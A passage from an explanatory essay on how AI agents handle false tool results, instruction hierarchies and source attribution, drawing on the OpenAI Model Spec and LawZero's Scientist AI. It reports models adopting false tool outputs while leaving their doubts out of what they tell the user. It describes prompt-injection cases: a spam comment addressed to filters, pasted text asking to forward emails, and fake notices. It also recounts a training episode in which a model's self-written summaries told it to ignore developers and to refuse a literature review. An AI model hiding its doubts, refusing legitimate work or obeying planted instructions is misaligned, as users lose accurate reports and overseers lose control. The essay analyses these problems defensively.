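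The errors mattered more in longer tasks. In one test, agents had to look up a fact and use it in a calculation. Accuracy was above 98% when both tools were right and between 19.8% and 26.2% when both were wrong. In another test, a sub-agent's report on a long story contained one false sentence that pointed to a wrong answer in a multiple-choice question, and models chose that answer 94.7% of the time. The models had not read the story, so they had little basis for rejecting the report. The reported override rate of 91.9% is less informative than it looks, because models scored only 40.3% unaided with four options to choose from, so some of the answers they were counted as knowing must have been guesses.

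### The same number from a user

Yang and colleagues also gave six of the models the same false content outside a tool call, either as something the user had found or under the heading "Context". The table shows adoption rates for plausible or milder errors.

| | From the tool (%) | From the user (%) | Under "Context" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 75.4 | 77.4 | 82.7 |
| Sub-agent | 39.0 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
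| Code executor | 40.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

For search results and summaries, the route made little difference, except that models adopted search errors somewhat more often under the heading. For calculations, the route made a large difference. The models rejected nearly all the wrong numbers from users, so they could evidently do the arithmetic. When the numbers were correct, accuracy was only about three points lower if they came from users rather than from the tool.

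Models may treat a number from a user as a report to check and a number from a code executor as an observation. They would be right to trust the executor more, since people misremember figures far more often than Python miscalculates. But the source of the number was not the only thing that changed. Yang and colleagues told the models to use the tool to solve the arithmetic problem, while their search and sub-agent prompts only mentioned that a tool was available. The models also had no tool when the number came from the user. The instruction to use the tool may explain part of the gap, and may also explain why the gap appeared for only one tool.

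The result means that a developer who tests a model by pasting false figures into a prompt, and sees it reject them, has learned little about what it will do when a program returns the same figures.

### Doubts that do not reach the user

When a model adopted false content from search or the code executor, its final answer included a warning to the user 4.2% of the time. Most of these warnings came from Muse Glimmer, which included a warning in 53.3% of its search answers that contained an error. Without Muse Glimmer, the overall rate was 1.5%.

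The models had often detected a problem. Yang and colleagues could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models. When these models adopted a milder code error, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% and 96.0% of runs, respectively. It contained the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2%. One model never warned the user, and the other did so in 6.9% of runs. The conflict figures somewhat overstate how often the reasoning expressed doubt about the tool, because the label "conflict" also covered remarks about rounding and formatting. For the GPT and Gemini models, only summaries of the reasoning were available, and the GPT summaries mentioned a conflict in fewer than 15% of cases.

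Expressing doubt does not necessarily help either. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Blindly Trust It* that Qwen 2.5 7B often wrote more hesitantly when its search results were misleading, but could still follow them. Hesitant wording at the first step was associated with failure more often than with recovery.

Models only had to end with a line giving the final answer, so they could have included a warning before it. A model that had worked out the correct value could have added one sentence, such as "The program returned 18.3, but my own working gives 16.6." The user would then know that 18.3 came from the program and have a reason to check it, even if the model went on to pick the wrong value.

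### Remedies and what they cost

The bluntest remedy for wrong results is to remove the tool. Zhang and colleagues compared agents that received correct results, misleading results or no evidence. In a small calculator test, Qwen 2.5 7B solved 83% of problems with correct results, 52% with none and 14% with false ones. On questions that required combining facts from several pages, GPT-4o scored 65.8 out of 100 with correct search results, 52.7 with none and 2.8 with passages from the wrong pages. With the wrong passages, GPT-4o used nearly all of its eight permitted steps on average, so its low score partly reflects continued searching when it should have answered from memory, not just belief in false information. When the first search was misleading but later ones were correct, Qwen recovered most of its accuracy.

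Zhang and colleagues also tried accepting a result only if repeated queries gave consistent answers. This helped Qwen but harmed Llama 3.1 8B. Rejecting a bad result helps only if the agent has a better answer to fall back on. Repeating a query also won't expose a tool that makes the same mistake every time, as their false calculator did when given the same sum again.

Yang and colleagues tested three additional prompt instructions on six models. *Compare* was an instruction to check the tool's result against the model's own knowledge and the terms of the task. *Verify* was an instruction to make one substantially different check if the result conflicted with either. *Disclose* was an instruction to state the competing claims and the basis for each. In each cell below, the first figure is the model's accuracy when the tool was right, and the second is how often the model adopted the tool's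 result when it was wrong.

| | No addition (%) | Compare (%) | Verify (%) | Disclose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 94.2 / 75.4 | 90.9 / 67.6 | 94.2 / 70.0 | 93.3 / 72.0 |
| Sub-agent | 68.1 / 39.0 | 63.7 / 29.3 | 69.9 / 35.2 | 66.4 / 38.0 |
| Code executor | 99.8 / 40.2 | 100.0 / 31.2 | 99.9 / 30.4 | 99.9 / 38.6 |

Verify is the best default, since it reduced adoption of false results for every tool without a measurable loss of accuracy. On matched search questions, Compare lowered accuracy by 3.3 points when results were correct and reduced adoption by 5.3 points when they were false. If adopting a false answer is as bad as losing a correct one, Compare is worth using for search only when more than 38% of results are wrong. For the sub-agent, the threshold is about 31%. Nearly all the accuracy loss in search came from Qwen3 30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%, while the other five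 models changed by less than a point.

The table is unfair to Disclose, because an answer that warned the user but settled on the false value still counts as adoption.

Labels on the search results had less effect than prompts. Yang and colleagues marked every altered result with a source (Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X) or a reliability (0.10, 0.50, 0.95, "low" or "high") and told the models to consider it. On average, the models adopted the altered results 75.4% of the time without labels, 74.9% with "high" and 70.3% with "low". Even with a reliability of 0.10, the rate was 71.5%. With source labels, it ranged from 71.1% to 72.4%. Without the instruction to consider them, none of the labels had a statistically significant average effect.

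This is consistent with Schuster and colleagues' finding that models rank sources. All the results in a search had the same label, so the labels could help a model choose between the results and its memory, but not among the results. Yang and colleagues also labeled only false results, so their experiment does not measure how much labeling a correct result "low" would reduce accuracy.

Further training did little good and some harm. Yang and colleagues trained three models on search tasks:

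- Imitating successful runs lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy with correct results by 11.0 points and raised its adoption of false ones by 12.1. Including runs that resisted false results barely improved this.
- Training on pairs of responses, with the resistant one marked as better, lowered adoption in all three models. The largest drop was 4.7 points, at a cost of 1.7 points of accuracy.
- Rewarding correct answers, whether the results were true or false, kept accuracy within a point but raised adoption in two of the three models.

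The experiments were small. The first method used at most 258 example runs, all from a Qwen model even when the model being trained was GPT-OSS or Gemma, so the results are weak evidence of what a large developer could achieve.

Yang and colleagues also tried steering, which evidently can stop a model from repeating a false number without leading it to the right one. They found that a simple classifier could use a model's internal numbers to identify, almost perfectly, whether a code result the model had accepted was true or false. Pushing Qwen3 30B gently in the "false result" direction cut adoption from 58% to 45% and raised accuracy with false results from 23% to 29%, with no loss when results were correct. A push four times as strong cut adoption to 3%, but accuracy with correct results fell from 100% to 10%. With Gemma 4 31B, even the gentle push lowered accuracy with false results,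 from 17% to 7%.

### Many tools at once

In these experiments, the only other source of information was usually the model's memory. But agents that write financial reports may call 10 to 20 tools for a single question, and the tools can contradict one another. For *CryptoAnalystBench*, Eswaran, Golev and colleagues (2026) collected 198 questions that people had asked a cryptocurrency assistant, then had five models answer them using price databases, web search and other tools. Human annotators identified seven recurring types of error, and a language model then looked for them in all the answers.

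One type of failure is not reconciling sources. When asked which coins were breaking their all-time highs, a model listed a record price of $0.195 for one coin, while another tool gave $0.1812. The two figures might refer to different exchanges or dates, but the model did not mention the discrepancy. The rate of such failures ranged from 5.6% of answers for GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 to 9.6% for Qwen 235B.

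Checking citations doesn't catch this error, because each record price matches the output of the tool it came from. At least 87% of each model's factual claims had a citation, and no more than 5.5% lacked support in the tool outputs. Finding the conflict requires comparing the sources with each other.

The failure rates are shares of all answers, not just those where tools disagreed, so they can't be compared with Yang and colleagues' adoption rates. They also depend on the automatic classifier, which agreed with human annotators 93.45% of the time. That is weak evidence that the classifier detects an error this rare, because one that never flagged a reconciliation failure would be right in at least 90% of cases.

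Eswaran and colleagues had the models prefer data from structured programming interfaces to search results. They also added information about dates and used special prompts for some tasks. Together, these changes improved the depth and relevance of stronger models' answers but made weaker models' answers worse. The preference for structured interfaces suits live prices, since a web page may show yesterday's figure. But in the bridge example, it would favour the route planner, a structured interface, over the council's closure notice, which came from a web search.

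## Authority to give instructions and credibility as evidence

The haulage company's right to tell its assistant to avoid toll roads is separate from whether its statement about the bridge is true. *Authority* is the right of a party to have its instructions followed. *Credibility* is how far a party's reports should move belief about the facts, which the odds rule measures with a likelihood ratio. A party can have either one without the other:

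| | Reliable about the bridge | Unreliable about the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| May instruct the assistant | A dispatcher parked beside the bridge | A company working from last month's list of closures |
| May not instruct the assistant | A sensor on the barrier | An anonymous forum post |

Credibility and authority also vary with the subject. The company probably knows the weight of its own lorries better than the council does. A driver who is allowed to choose the destination may still have no right to lift the ban on tolls.

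Authority and credibility affect a decision at different points. In the earlier example with three sources, the reports gave a probability of 0.72 that the bridge was closed. Suppose the direct route takes 30 minutes if the bridge is open and 90 if the lorry has to turn back. Its expected time is 0.28 × 30 + 0.72 × 90, or about 73 minutes. A toll road takes 50 minutes and a longer free road takes 70. The toll road would be best, but the company's instruction rules it out, so the assistant should take the free road. The instruction doesn't change the probability that the bridge is closed. If the assistant instead decided what to believe by rank, it would believe the company, which is right 60% of the time, over the council, which is right 90%, and send the lorry to the bridge.

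For some facts, the source with the authority to give instructions is usually also the most credible. If the system prompt gives the company's refund period as 30 days and a web page gives it as 14, the model should usually use the 30-day figure, because the company sets the period. The prompt may still be out of date, for example if someone pasted in last year's policy.

### The instruction hierarchy

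An *instruction hierarchy* is a ranking that determines which instruction a model should follow when two conflict. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024) proposed the version that most later work uses, in which the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks tool results. The ranking is partly a defence against *prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in text that the system will read.

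The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions in five levels of authority. "Root" rules are at the top, and no message can override them. They are followed by system messages from OpenAI, instructions from developers (the operators), instructions from users, and finally guidelines, which are defaults that context alone can override. Tool results, attachments, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information.

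The model first collects every instruction that might apply. It then discards any that conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction, was replaced by a later message at the same level, or is probably mistaken.

A party with authority can give limited authority to a text that has none of its own. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's system prompt quotes a customer's preferences and tells the model to use them for style only. The customer wants every reply to end with a thank-you message and wants to receive any shipping discount they ask for. The model should add the thank-you message but refuse free shipping.

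Delegation can also be implicit. A user who asks a coding assistant to add a feature normally expects it to follow the project's README file, even though the file reaches the model as a tool result. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list this as an October 2025 clarification. The model is supposed to consider how much the user probably knows about the file. It should ignore instructions unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk. If an instruction may be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask.

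OpenAI has since replaced this version. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), published on October 29, announced a Spec organised around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two texts and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", although the rule about controlling side effects moved from root level to user level, where users can override it. The Spec describes a goal that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not fully meet, as CNA reported in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

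Anthropic also lists the parties, or "principals", whose instructions its Claude models should weigh: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the users. Documents and tool results are not on the list. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies less on fixed rules than the Model Spec does. It mostly sets out factors for the model to weigh, on the theory that a model that thoroughly understands its situation could work out suitable rules itself. This should help in cases that no rule anticipated, but it makes it harder for an operator to predict what the model will do with an instruction in a retrieved file.

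### Do models follow the ranking?

The simplest way to teach a model the hierarchy is to describe it in the system prompt. Wallace and colleagues wrote a prompt that gave each type of message a priority number and told the model to disregard instructions that conflicted with higher-priority ones. Training the model on examples of such conflicts made it much more robust than the prompt did, and in some cases combining the two worked best. OpenAI has continued to train models on such conflicts and found that the trained models responded better to safety rules in system prompts and were more resistant to instructions planted in tool results.

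The effect of training can vary greatly between models. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) measured how well two small models could identify the language of a text, first with only the task instruction and then with a lower-priority instruction that contradicted it. The third column shows the results with the contradictory instruction after direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of responses to train a model to favour the better one.

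| Language detection score | Task alone | With conflict | With conflict, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 95.8 | 4.5 | 70.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0 | 0.6 | 15.2 |

Training recovered about 73% of the lost score for Qwen and 15% for Llama. Before training, both models could do the task almost perfectly, so their failures under conflict were not due to a lack of ability.

A model can also appear to respect the hierarchy when it doesn't. Suppose an operator asks for formal English, a user asks for slang, and the model writes formally 70% of the time. If it writes formally just as often when both requests are in the user's message, the operator's rank made no difference, and the model tends to write formally anyway.

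*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) corrects for this. It tests eight models on 41 conflicts over matters such as output language, formatting and tone. Each pair of opposing constraints is tested with one in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, then with both in the user's message. The split version is run both ways, so that each constraint appears in the system prompt. The resulting score is zero if a constraint's position has no effect.

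Gemma 4 31B (+0.45), gpt-oss-20b (+0.20) and Gemma 4 E4B (+0.19) followed the system prompt more often than expected from their behaviour when both constraints were in one message. Two models showed no effect. The two Llama models (−0.29 and −0.26) and Qwen 2.5 7B (−0.15) followed it less often than expected. When the user's message was worded like an attempt to get round the model's rules, the Llamas almost never followed the system prompt. The three models with positive scores showed no comparable drop.

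These are small or medium-sized open-weight models, and the leading commercial models may do better. But operators who build on models like these can't assume that putting a rule in the system prompt gives it any priority.

Other 2026 benchmarks include tool results. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) has one track in which users challenge the operator's rules and another in which text from a tool interferes with the user's task. It covers seven kinds of requirement, including output format, permitted topics and limits on disclosure. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tests conflicts between system and user, system and tool, and user and tool in 78,894 cases. It keeps each conflict the same and varies which of six languages the competing instructions are in. As the title indicates, compliance depends on the language, although an instruction's language doesn't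 affect who is entitled to give it.

Most of these conflicts are about how the model should respond, so the designers can grade an answer without deciding which source is factually correct. The tests therefore measure obedience separately from factual judgment, but they can't show whether a model that has learned to obey its operator has also learned to believe the operator over a better-informed source.

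### Cases that mix instructions and facts

When a tool result contradicts a system prompt, the assistant's response should depend on whether the prompt states a fact or gives an instruction. Suppose a tool retrieves a council notice that a bridge is closed. If the company wrote "The bridge is open" in the system prompt, the assistant should weigh that claim against the notice. If the company wrote "Plan routes as if the bridge were open", the assistant can do so without believing that the bridge is open, since the company may be planning for next month. But it should mention the assumption to anyone who might drive the route today.

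"Tell drivers that the bridge is open" is harder, because it is an instruction to make a claim. The company has some authority over what its assistant talks about. But a driver who asks about the bridge wants to know whether it is open, and someone most likely wrote the instruction before the closure. OpenAI's rules let a model set aside an instruction it suspects is mistaken. A good answer would be "The company lists the bridge as open, but the council has announced a closure."

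Suppose the route planner returns the message "Busy. Wait 30 seconds before retrying." Tools have no authority to give orders, but the agent can read the message as a report that the service will reject requests for the next 30 seconds. That gives it a good reason to wait, because waiting serves the user's goal. An agent that ignored every order in a tool result would keep sending requests and probably keep failing. If the message gives a wait of ten hours and the lorry leaves in one hour, waiting no longer serves the goal, and the agent should try another planner or tell the dispatcher.

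The October 2026 Model Spec has a similar example, which Mowshowitz quotes. A user asks for chicken pad thai from any nearby restaurant, and the model finds an old order confirmation email in which the user noted a severe peanut allergy. The email is strong evidence of something the user would care about, but it isn't an instruction about the new order. OpenAI therefore wants the model to ask whether to add a note, and considers it wrong either to ignore the allergy or to add the note silently. Mowshowitz agrees with the general point but finds pad thai an odd choice, since it normally comes with crushed peanuts.

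When a user asks the system to follow a retrieved recipe, the user gives the recipe authority over the cooking. The system should then set the oven as the recipe directs, but the request doesn't cover an instruction on the same page to sign up for a newsletter. Having this authority also doesn't make the recipe accurate. If a recipe gives the oven temperature as 350 degrees, the unit is probably Fahrenheit, and a system that set a Celsius oven to 350 instead of about 177 would burn the dish.

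Whether a text counts as data or as an instruction can depend on the user's request, so a system can't always tell from the text alone. In an example from *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), an operator forbids sharing project details outside the organisation, and a tool returns an email. If the user has asked for a summary of the emails, this one is data to report. Under a different request, the same email implies a directive to share project details, which conflicts with the operator's rule.

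Two instructions from the same operator may conflict, such as "use the fastest route" and "avoid toll roads". Credibility can't decide between them, because instructions are not true or false. Often the system can satisfy both, here by taking the fastest route without tolls. If it can't, OpenAI's rule is that a later message replaces an earlier one with the same level of authority. This rule makes sense for instructions because someone with authority can change their mind, but it would be wrong for reports, because a newer report doesn't cancel an older one.

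The rule about later messages doesn't help when both instructions are in one system prompt. In that case, OpenAI wants the model to consider the overall purpose of the deployment. Evidence is useful here because what the operator now wants is a question of fact. A date beside one of the instructions, or a mention of a toll contract that has since expired, could show which instruction the operator still wants followed.

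*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) assigns a rank to each instruction, because a single message can contain instructions from several parties. A company's system prompt, for example, might combine rules from head office, a regional manager and a customer. Current methods rank whole messages by role, and models learn a fixed set of roles in training, so the regional manager's rules get no separate rank.

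### The argument about planted instructions

If a system takes as given only that its sources said something, not that it is true, planted instructions might seem harmless. When a web page contains the words "do y", the system records that the page contains those words. This gives it no reason to do y unless someone with authority has told it to follow the page's instructions.

A model can treat an instruction in retrieved content as evidence without following it. OpenAI describes a spam filter that receives a comment promoting a digital coin, with an added line telling language models that the comment is not spam. A model that accepts the line lets the comment through, but the line's presence is strong evidence of spam, since people writing genuine comments seldom address a spam filter. Suppose one comment in five is spam, and such a line appears in one spam comment in 100 and one genuine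 comment in 10,000. Finding the line then raises the odds of spam from 1/4 to 25, a probability of 0.96.

The argument holds for a real system only if the labels are correct. A user may paste an article into a message without quotation marks, not having noticed that it ends with a request to forward private emails. Because the request is in the user's message, it has the user's authority. OpenAI wants the model to guess where the pasted text begins and ends and to treat it as quoted. In its example, the model summarises the article, then asks whether the user wants the emails forwarded. A model that guesses wrong can treat pasted text as the user's instructions or, if it is too cautious, query requests that the user did write.

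The model also has to follow the labels, which depends on its training. The experiments on the hierarchy test whether models do this, and some do badly. Even a low failure rate adds up. If an agent encounters one planted instruction a day and has an independent 1% chance of following each, the chance that it follows at least one within a year is about 97%.

The system must also preserve labels when it rewrites its context. During training, one of OpenAI's Astra models wrote summaries of long tasks so that it could continue them in a fresh context. OpenAI found 27 summaries with stray instructions that nobody had planted, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *OpenAI обнаружила, как невыпущенная Astra сама писала себе инструкции для обхода ограничений* (2026). One summary included an instruction to ignore the developer's messages as compromised. The model recognised this as untrusted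 and went on checking whether a library held certain books. In another case, the model had to review research on treating uterine fibroids and include a bibliography. The summary added a 30-word limit and ruled out tools and sources, and the model followed these instructions and returned a short refusal.

Such episodes were very rare. None of the stray instructions recurred when OpenAI regenerated the full summaries, and they recurred less than 1% of the time when it regenerated only the text from the point where the instruction began. The episodes came from a separate training run and do not affect the final Astra model.

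The error in the fibroid case is hard to prevent with a label. Under OpenAI's rules, a summary that the model wrote has no authority. But the summary has to include what the user asked for, and a user might well request a 30-word limit. In the next context, the model has to determine whether the user set that limit. This is a question of fact, and the summary may be the only evidence. If the summary falsely attributes the limit to the user, the model can follow an instruction that nobody with authority gave. Keeping the user's original message alongside the summary would let the model check whether the user set the limit.

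Bengio and colleagues make a more ambitious version of the argument for their proposed Scientist AI, whose training data would record who said what. They intend the model to treat a goal expressed in a text as evidence about the text's author, rather than adopt the goal. The model only estimates probabilities, and separate code takes any actions, so an instruction in its data cannot directly trigger an action. The proposal still depends on correct labelling, and they list requirements for the labelling step but give no algorithm. Their safety argument covers the predictor, but not every agent that someone might build around it.

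Operators can also enforce authority outside the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that application code check every tool call against what the user has authorised, and that a person approve payments, data exports and destructive operations. These checks work even if the model misreads a label, provided the code does not rely on the model for the user's permissions.

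None of this protects a system from false claims. Someone who wants lorries to avoid a bridge can plant a fake closure notice instead of an instruction. The system may label the notice correctly and give it no authority, but still take the detour because it treats the closure as fact. The experiments with altered search results showed that models often adopt plausible falsehoods. A permission check would not stop the detour either, because the agent is allowed to choose the route.

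## Recording who said what in training data, prompts and memory

A correct label on a fake closure notice helps only if the system still treats whether the bridge is closed as an open question after reading the notice. Bengio and colleagues want models to learn this from training data that separates what someone said from what is true. Developers have also added source information to prompts and ordinary training text, mostly for other reasons. Agents need the same information in the notes they keep for later.

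### Two kinds of training record

An ordinary language model learns to predict web pages as they are written, so if the web filled up with pages stating that the Earth is flat, a model trained on them would learn to write that too. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues at the nonprofit LawZero use this example to explain why they would rewrite the data before training.

The rewriting, called *contextualization*, turns source material into two kinds of record. A *factual observation* gives a directly measured value, the output of a program that has run, or a proven statement. A *communication act* records that a named party said something, with its source, place of publication and date. Anything that does not clearly qualify as a factual observation becomes a communication act.

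Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Flat Earth Society, whose FAQ explains gravity by claiming that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The training data would accurately record that the FAQ made this claim in 2025. Whether the Earth really accelerates upward is a *latent variable*, meaning something the system has to infer because the data never show it directly. The researchers expect the system to give the claim a negligible probability because it fits so badly with the rest of the data.

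Some text, such as "Hello!", is neither true nor false, but a statement that somebody said it, such as "Yoshua uttered 'Hello!'", is one or the other. "Red is the best color" expresses a preference, although it is worded like a claim about the world, so it too is recorded as something somebody said.

The trained system, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns a probability. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and the output is 0.05. The ideal answer to a query y in a context x is

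P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

where P_0 is the prior and D_n is the set of n training records. This is conditioning on reports, as in the odds rule, applied to a whole training set instead of three messages about a bridge.

A second component, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that might account for a record. If a record contains a claim, one of the proposals must be that the claim is true. The Predictor assigns probabilities to the proposals, and training adjusts them so that they explain the records well.

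Suppose the Predictor estimates that the bridge is closed on 10% of days, and that the council posts a notice on 90% of closed days and 1% of open days. It should then give a notice a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.099, and a notice should raise its probability of a closure to 0.09/0.099, or about 0.91. If notices appear on more than 9.9% of days, training can raise its estimate of how often the bridge is closed or of how often the council posts notices on open days, and other records are needed to determine which is right.

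Fornasiere and colleagues argue that every flat-Earth page teaches the model more about the people who write such pages, without necessarily making it agree with them. The model could still be persuaded, however. If it took 20 of the pages for independent reports with a reliability of 0.6, each would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and together they would multiply the odds on a flat Earth by about 3,300. Attribution stops the model from taking the claim as given, but to resist many pages repeating it, the model has to use what it has learned about the people who wrote them, including whether they copied one another.

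### What has to be true for this to work

Sorting errors do the most damage when they record a claim as a factual observation, because the Predictor takes the content of those observations as given. The formal model in Bengio and colleagues' paper assumes that only true statements enter the data this way. If the sorting step recorded two incompatible statements as observed, the posterior would again be undefined, the problem attribution was meant to remove. A single false observation is harder to spot, because an ideal reasoner would give it a probability of 1 and look for other explanations of the evidence against it.

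Recording information as something a source said is a good default. Storing a correct temperature as "the weather service reported 12 degrees" makes the system slightly less certain of it, but storing a rumour as a measurement can mislead the system about anything connected with the rumour.

It's less clear where to draw the line between facts and communication acts. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, and LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among its factual statements. Yet Bengio and colleagues also treat scientific theories that reach the system through publications as communication acts, so that it can weigh rival theories without accepting the current consensus. LawZero may mean only that factual wording suits such statements, since it also uses that wording for hypotheses. But someone will have to decide which theories count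 as settled.

Measurements raise the same difficulty. The jammed wind gauge described earlier would give a "directly measured value" of no wind, whatever the weather. Recording "the gauge showed no wind" would be safer, though it requires estimating one more likelihood.

Bengio and colleagues suggest data-quality checks to flag suspicious observations, but leave the sorting algorithm to others. That algorithm will probably use a language model, since it has to recognise quotation, sarcasm and hedging across billions of pages. The language model would then already need some of the judgement that models are supposed to learn from the sorted data.

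The data must also be informative. As the number of records n grows, the information that the data D_n provide about the world's causal model W must approach all the information that the observable variables O could provide. In symbols, I(D_n; W) must converge to I(O; W), where I is mutual information.

On 9.9% of days, the council posts a notice that the bridge is closed. Perhaps the bridge closes on 10% of days and the council is fairly accurate, or perhaps the bridge never closes and the council posts the notices for some other reason. Both explanations predict notices at the same rate, so no number of notices can distinguish them. A log from a sensor on the barrier would do so in a week or two. Such logs probably exist for bridges, but there are none for what a minister intended at a private meeting, and Bengio and colleagues accept that a system can at best estimate the probability of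 such things.

The method also assumes that the Predictor can learn what factual wording means outside mathematics and science, where nearly all text consists of communication acts. The Predictor might see factual wording mostly in statements about temperatures and theorems, and so learn little about what it means for a claim about medieval history to be true. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer must propose "x is true" for every recorded claim, so training covers factual wording wherever people make claims.

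That helps only if the variable means what it appears to mean. They expect it to, because people's statements are usually caused by facts about the world, and one fact can explain many statements. If a compound has a certain property, that explains what chemists in different countries and decades have written about it. A model that treated each statement as a separate event would need a separate explanation for each.

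This is plausible for chemistry but less so for gossip, since one press release can explain a thousand articles whether or not it is accurate. More generally, "x is true" is hard to distinguish from "people generally accept x" because the two agree on most questions. They differ on popular errors, which is where a truth-seeking system would be most useful. A Predictor whose "true" had drifted towards "generally accepted" would still pass most tests.

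Bengio and colleagues reply that a drifted meaning would have to stay consistent with paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements, and would explain the data less compactly than the intended one. That seems right where there are plenty of measurements, but where there are few, the drifted meaning would make the model's explanation of the data only slightly less compact.

Friedl and colleagues distinguish between truthfulness and honesty, which are easily confused here. An answer is truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. A system that believes a bridge is closed but answers "open" has given a truthful but dishonest answer if the bridge is open. They show that a capable system that knows its environment well enough will be truthful whenever it is honest. The reverse doesn't follow, so a developer who rewards true answers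 can't assume the resulting system is honest.

The Scientist AI design tries to narrow this gap by making the system express the latent variables it relies on in ordinary language. Those statements have to help predict the data, so an explanation that merely sounds good should make its predictions less accurate. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this solves only part of the problem, since the network could hold beliefs that it cannot express in language.

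The paper also answers the objection that sorting text in this way presupposes a view on whether moral claims can be true. It argues that everyone can agree that "Agent A said 'torture is wrong'" is either true or false. That settles how to store the remark, but not what the Predictor should return when somebody asks whether torture is wrong, and the paper doesn't guarantee that the Predictor would converge on the moral truth.

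Even if every premise holds, the Predictor approaches the posterior rather than the truth. A bad prior or thin data can make the posterior wrong, and the paper's definition of "honest" allows such mistakes. The aim is to rule out unwarranted confidence. At a tolerance of 0.1, for instance, the Predictor fails if it gives a claim more than 0.95 when the posterior gives it less than 0.90, or less than 0.05 when the posterior gives it more than 0.10. Such failures provably become rare with enough training, but the result depends mostly on the assumption that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask.

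### The missing experiment

The paper reports no experiments on contextualization but describes some worth running. A tester could ask for the probability that the Earth accelerates upward, which should be close to 0, and then for the probability that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated this, which should be close to 1. The tester could repeat both questions in other words and other languages, check that the probabilities of contradictory claims are consistent, and then move to subjects on which the training data contained almost only communication acts.

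Bengio and colleagues would train the Predictor from scratch so that it doesn't inherit habits from imitating human text. They add that fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data could still provide evidence about the approach. Fine-tuning would be far cheaper, so its results are the ones to look for first.

The case for contextualization so far rests on argument rather than experimental results. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way and plan to test each component at increasing scale. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core parts of the system. LawZero's research page listed no experiment on contextualization in late November, but it also left out the July paper, so the list may be out of date.

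### Asking for Bob's opinion

A prompt can also present a passage as a report of what someone said, without any training. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* to solve almost the opposite problem, because they worried that models ignored the text they were given. When a passage named Elon Musk as chief executive of Twitter, GPT-3.5 still answered with the name from its training data, Jack Dorsey.

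Their *opinion-based prompt* attributes the passage to an invented narrator. It begins "Bob said", gives the passage in quotation marks, and adds "in Bob's opinion?" to the end of the question. The idea is that people answer factual questions from memory, but need to know what Bob said to answer a question about his opinion.

Zhou and colleagues tested the prompt with Longpre and colleagues' substitution method, using only questions that the model had answered correctly without a passage. These are the results for GPT-3.5 on reading comprehension, with no worked examples in the prompt:

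| Prompt | Gave the false substitute (%) | Gave the original answer (%) | Memorization ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage and question only | 59.0 | 32.1 | 35.2 |
| "Based on the given text?" added to the question | 71.9 | 14.4 | 16.6 |
| Instruction to rely on the passage | 74.2 | 16.0 | 17.7 |
| Opinion-based | 79.4 | 9.8 | 11.0 |
| Opinion-based, with the instruction | 79.1 | 7.9 | 9.1 |

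Attributing the passage to Bob helped, but perhaps less than changing the question did. Adding "based on the given text?" to the question, without any narrator, reduced the memorization ratio about three quarters as much as the opinion-based prompt did. The paper's abstract reports large improvements, and the best memorization ratio in the paper is 3.0%. That result also required up to 16 worked examples containing false facts, and with those examples the plain prompt already reached 7.0%. Worked examples containing true facts made the plain prompt worse, raising its ratio to 53.3%, presumably because they gave the model no reason to rely on the passage over its memory.

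Llama 2 7B's ratio improved from 44.6% to 16.4% on the same kind of questions. The effect also varied with the task. When GPT-3.5 had to identify how two people or organisations in a passage were related, the opinion-based prompt lowered the ratio only from 22.5% to 20.5%.

Every substitute in these tests was false, so the prompt with the best score was the one that got the model to repeat the most falsehoods. This fits the aim of Zhou and colleagues, who wanted the model to be faithful to the passage. If Bob said that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, then "Taiwan" is the right answer to a question about Bob's opinion. In another of their examples, the passage states only that Bill Gates was born in Seattle, and the question is whether he founded Microsoft. They want the model to answer "I don't know", although a system asked about the world should say yes.

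The opinion-based prompt and the Scientist AI record have the same form, "S said x", and lead to different questions:

| | Opinion-based prompt | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| Taken as given | Bob said x | S asserted x, with place and date |
| Question | What does Bob think? | Is x true? |
| Right response if the source is wrong | x | A low probability for x |
| Needs the source's reliability | No | Yes |

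Problems arise when a product confuses a report of someone's opinion with a claim of fact. For example, if a system asks for Bob's opinion and then shows the user "Taiwan" without mentioning Bob, it presents his opinion as fact.

The prompt can still help a system judge truth by helping it read each source accurately. Before the system can weigh the council's notice against the route planner, it needs to know what the notice says, and the model's memory can distort its reading of the notice. The system could ask about each source separately ("according to this notice, is the bridge open to lorries today?") and pass the answers to another step that weighs them. The benefit is probably smaller than it was in 2023, because the newer models that Luo and colleagues tested already follow documents readily.

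### Web addresses in pretraining

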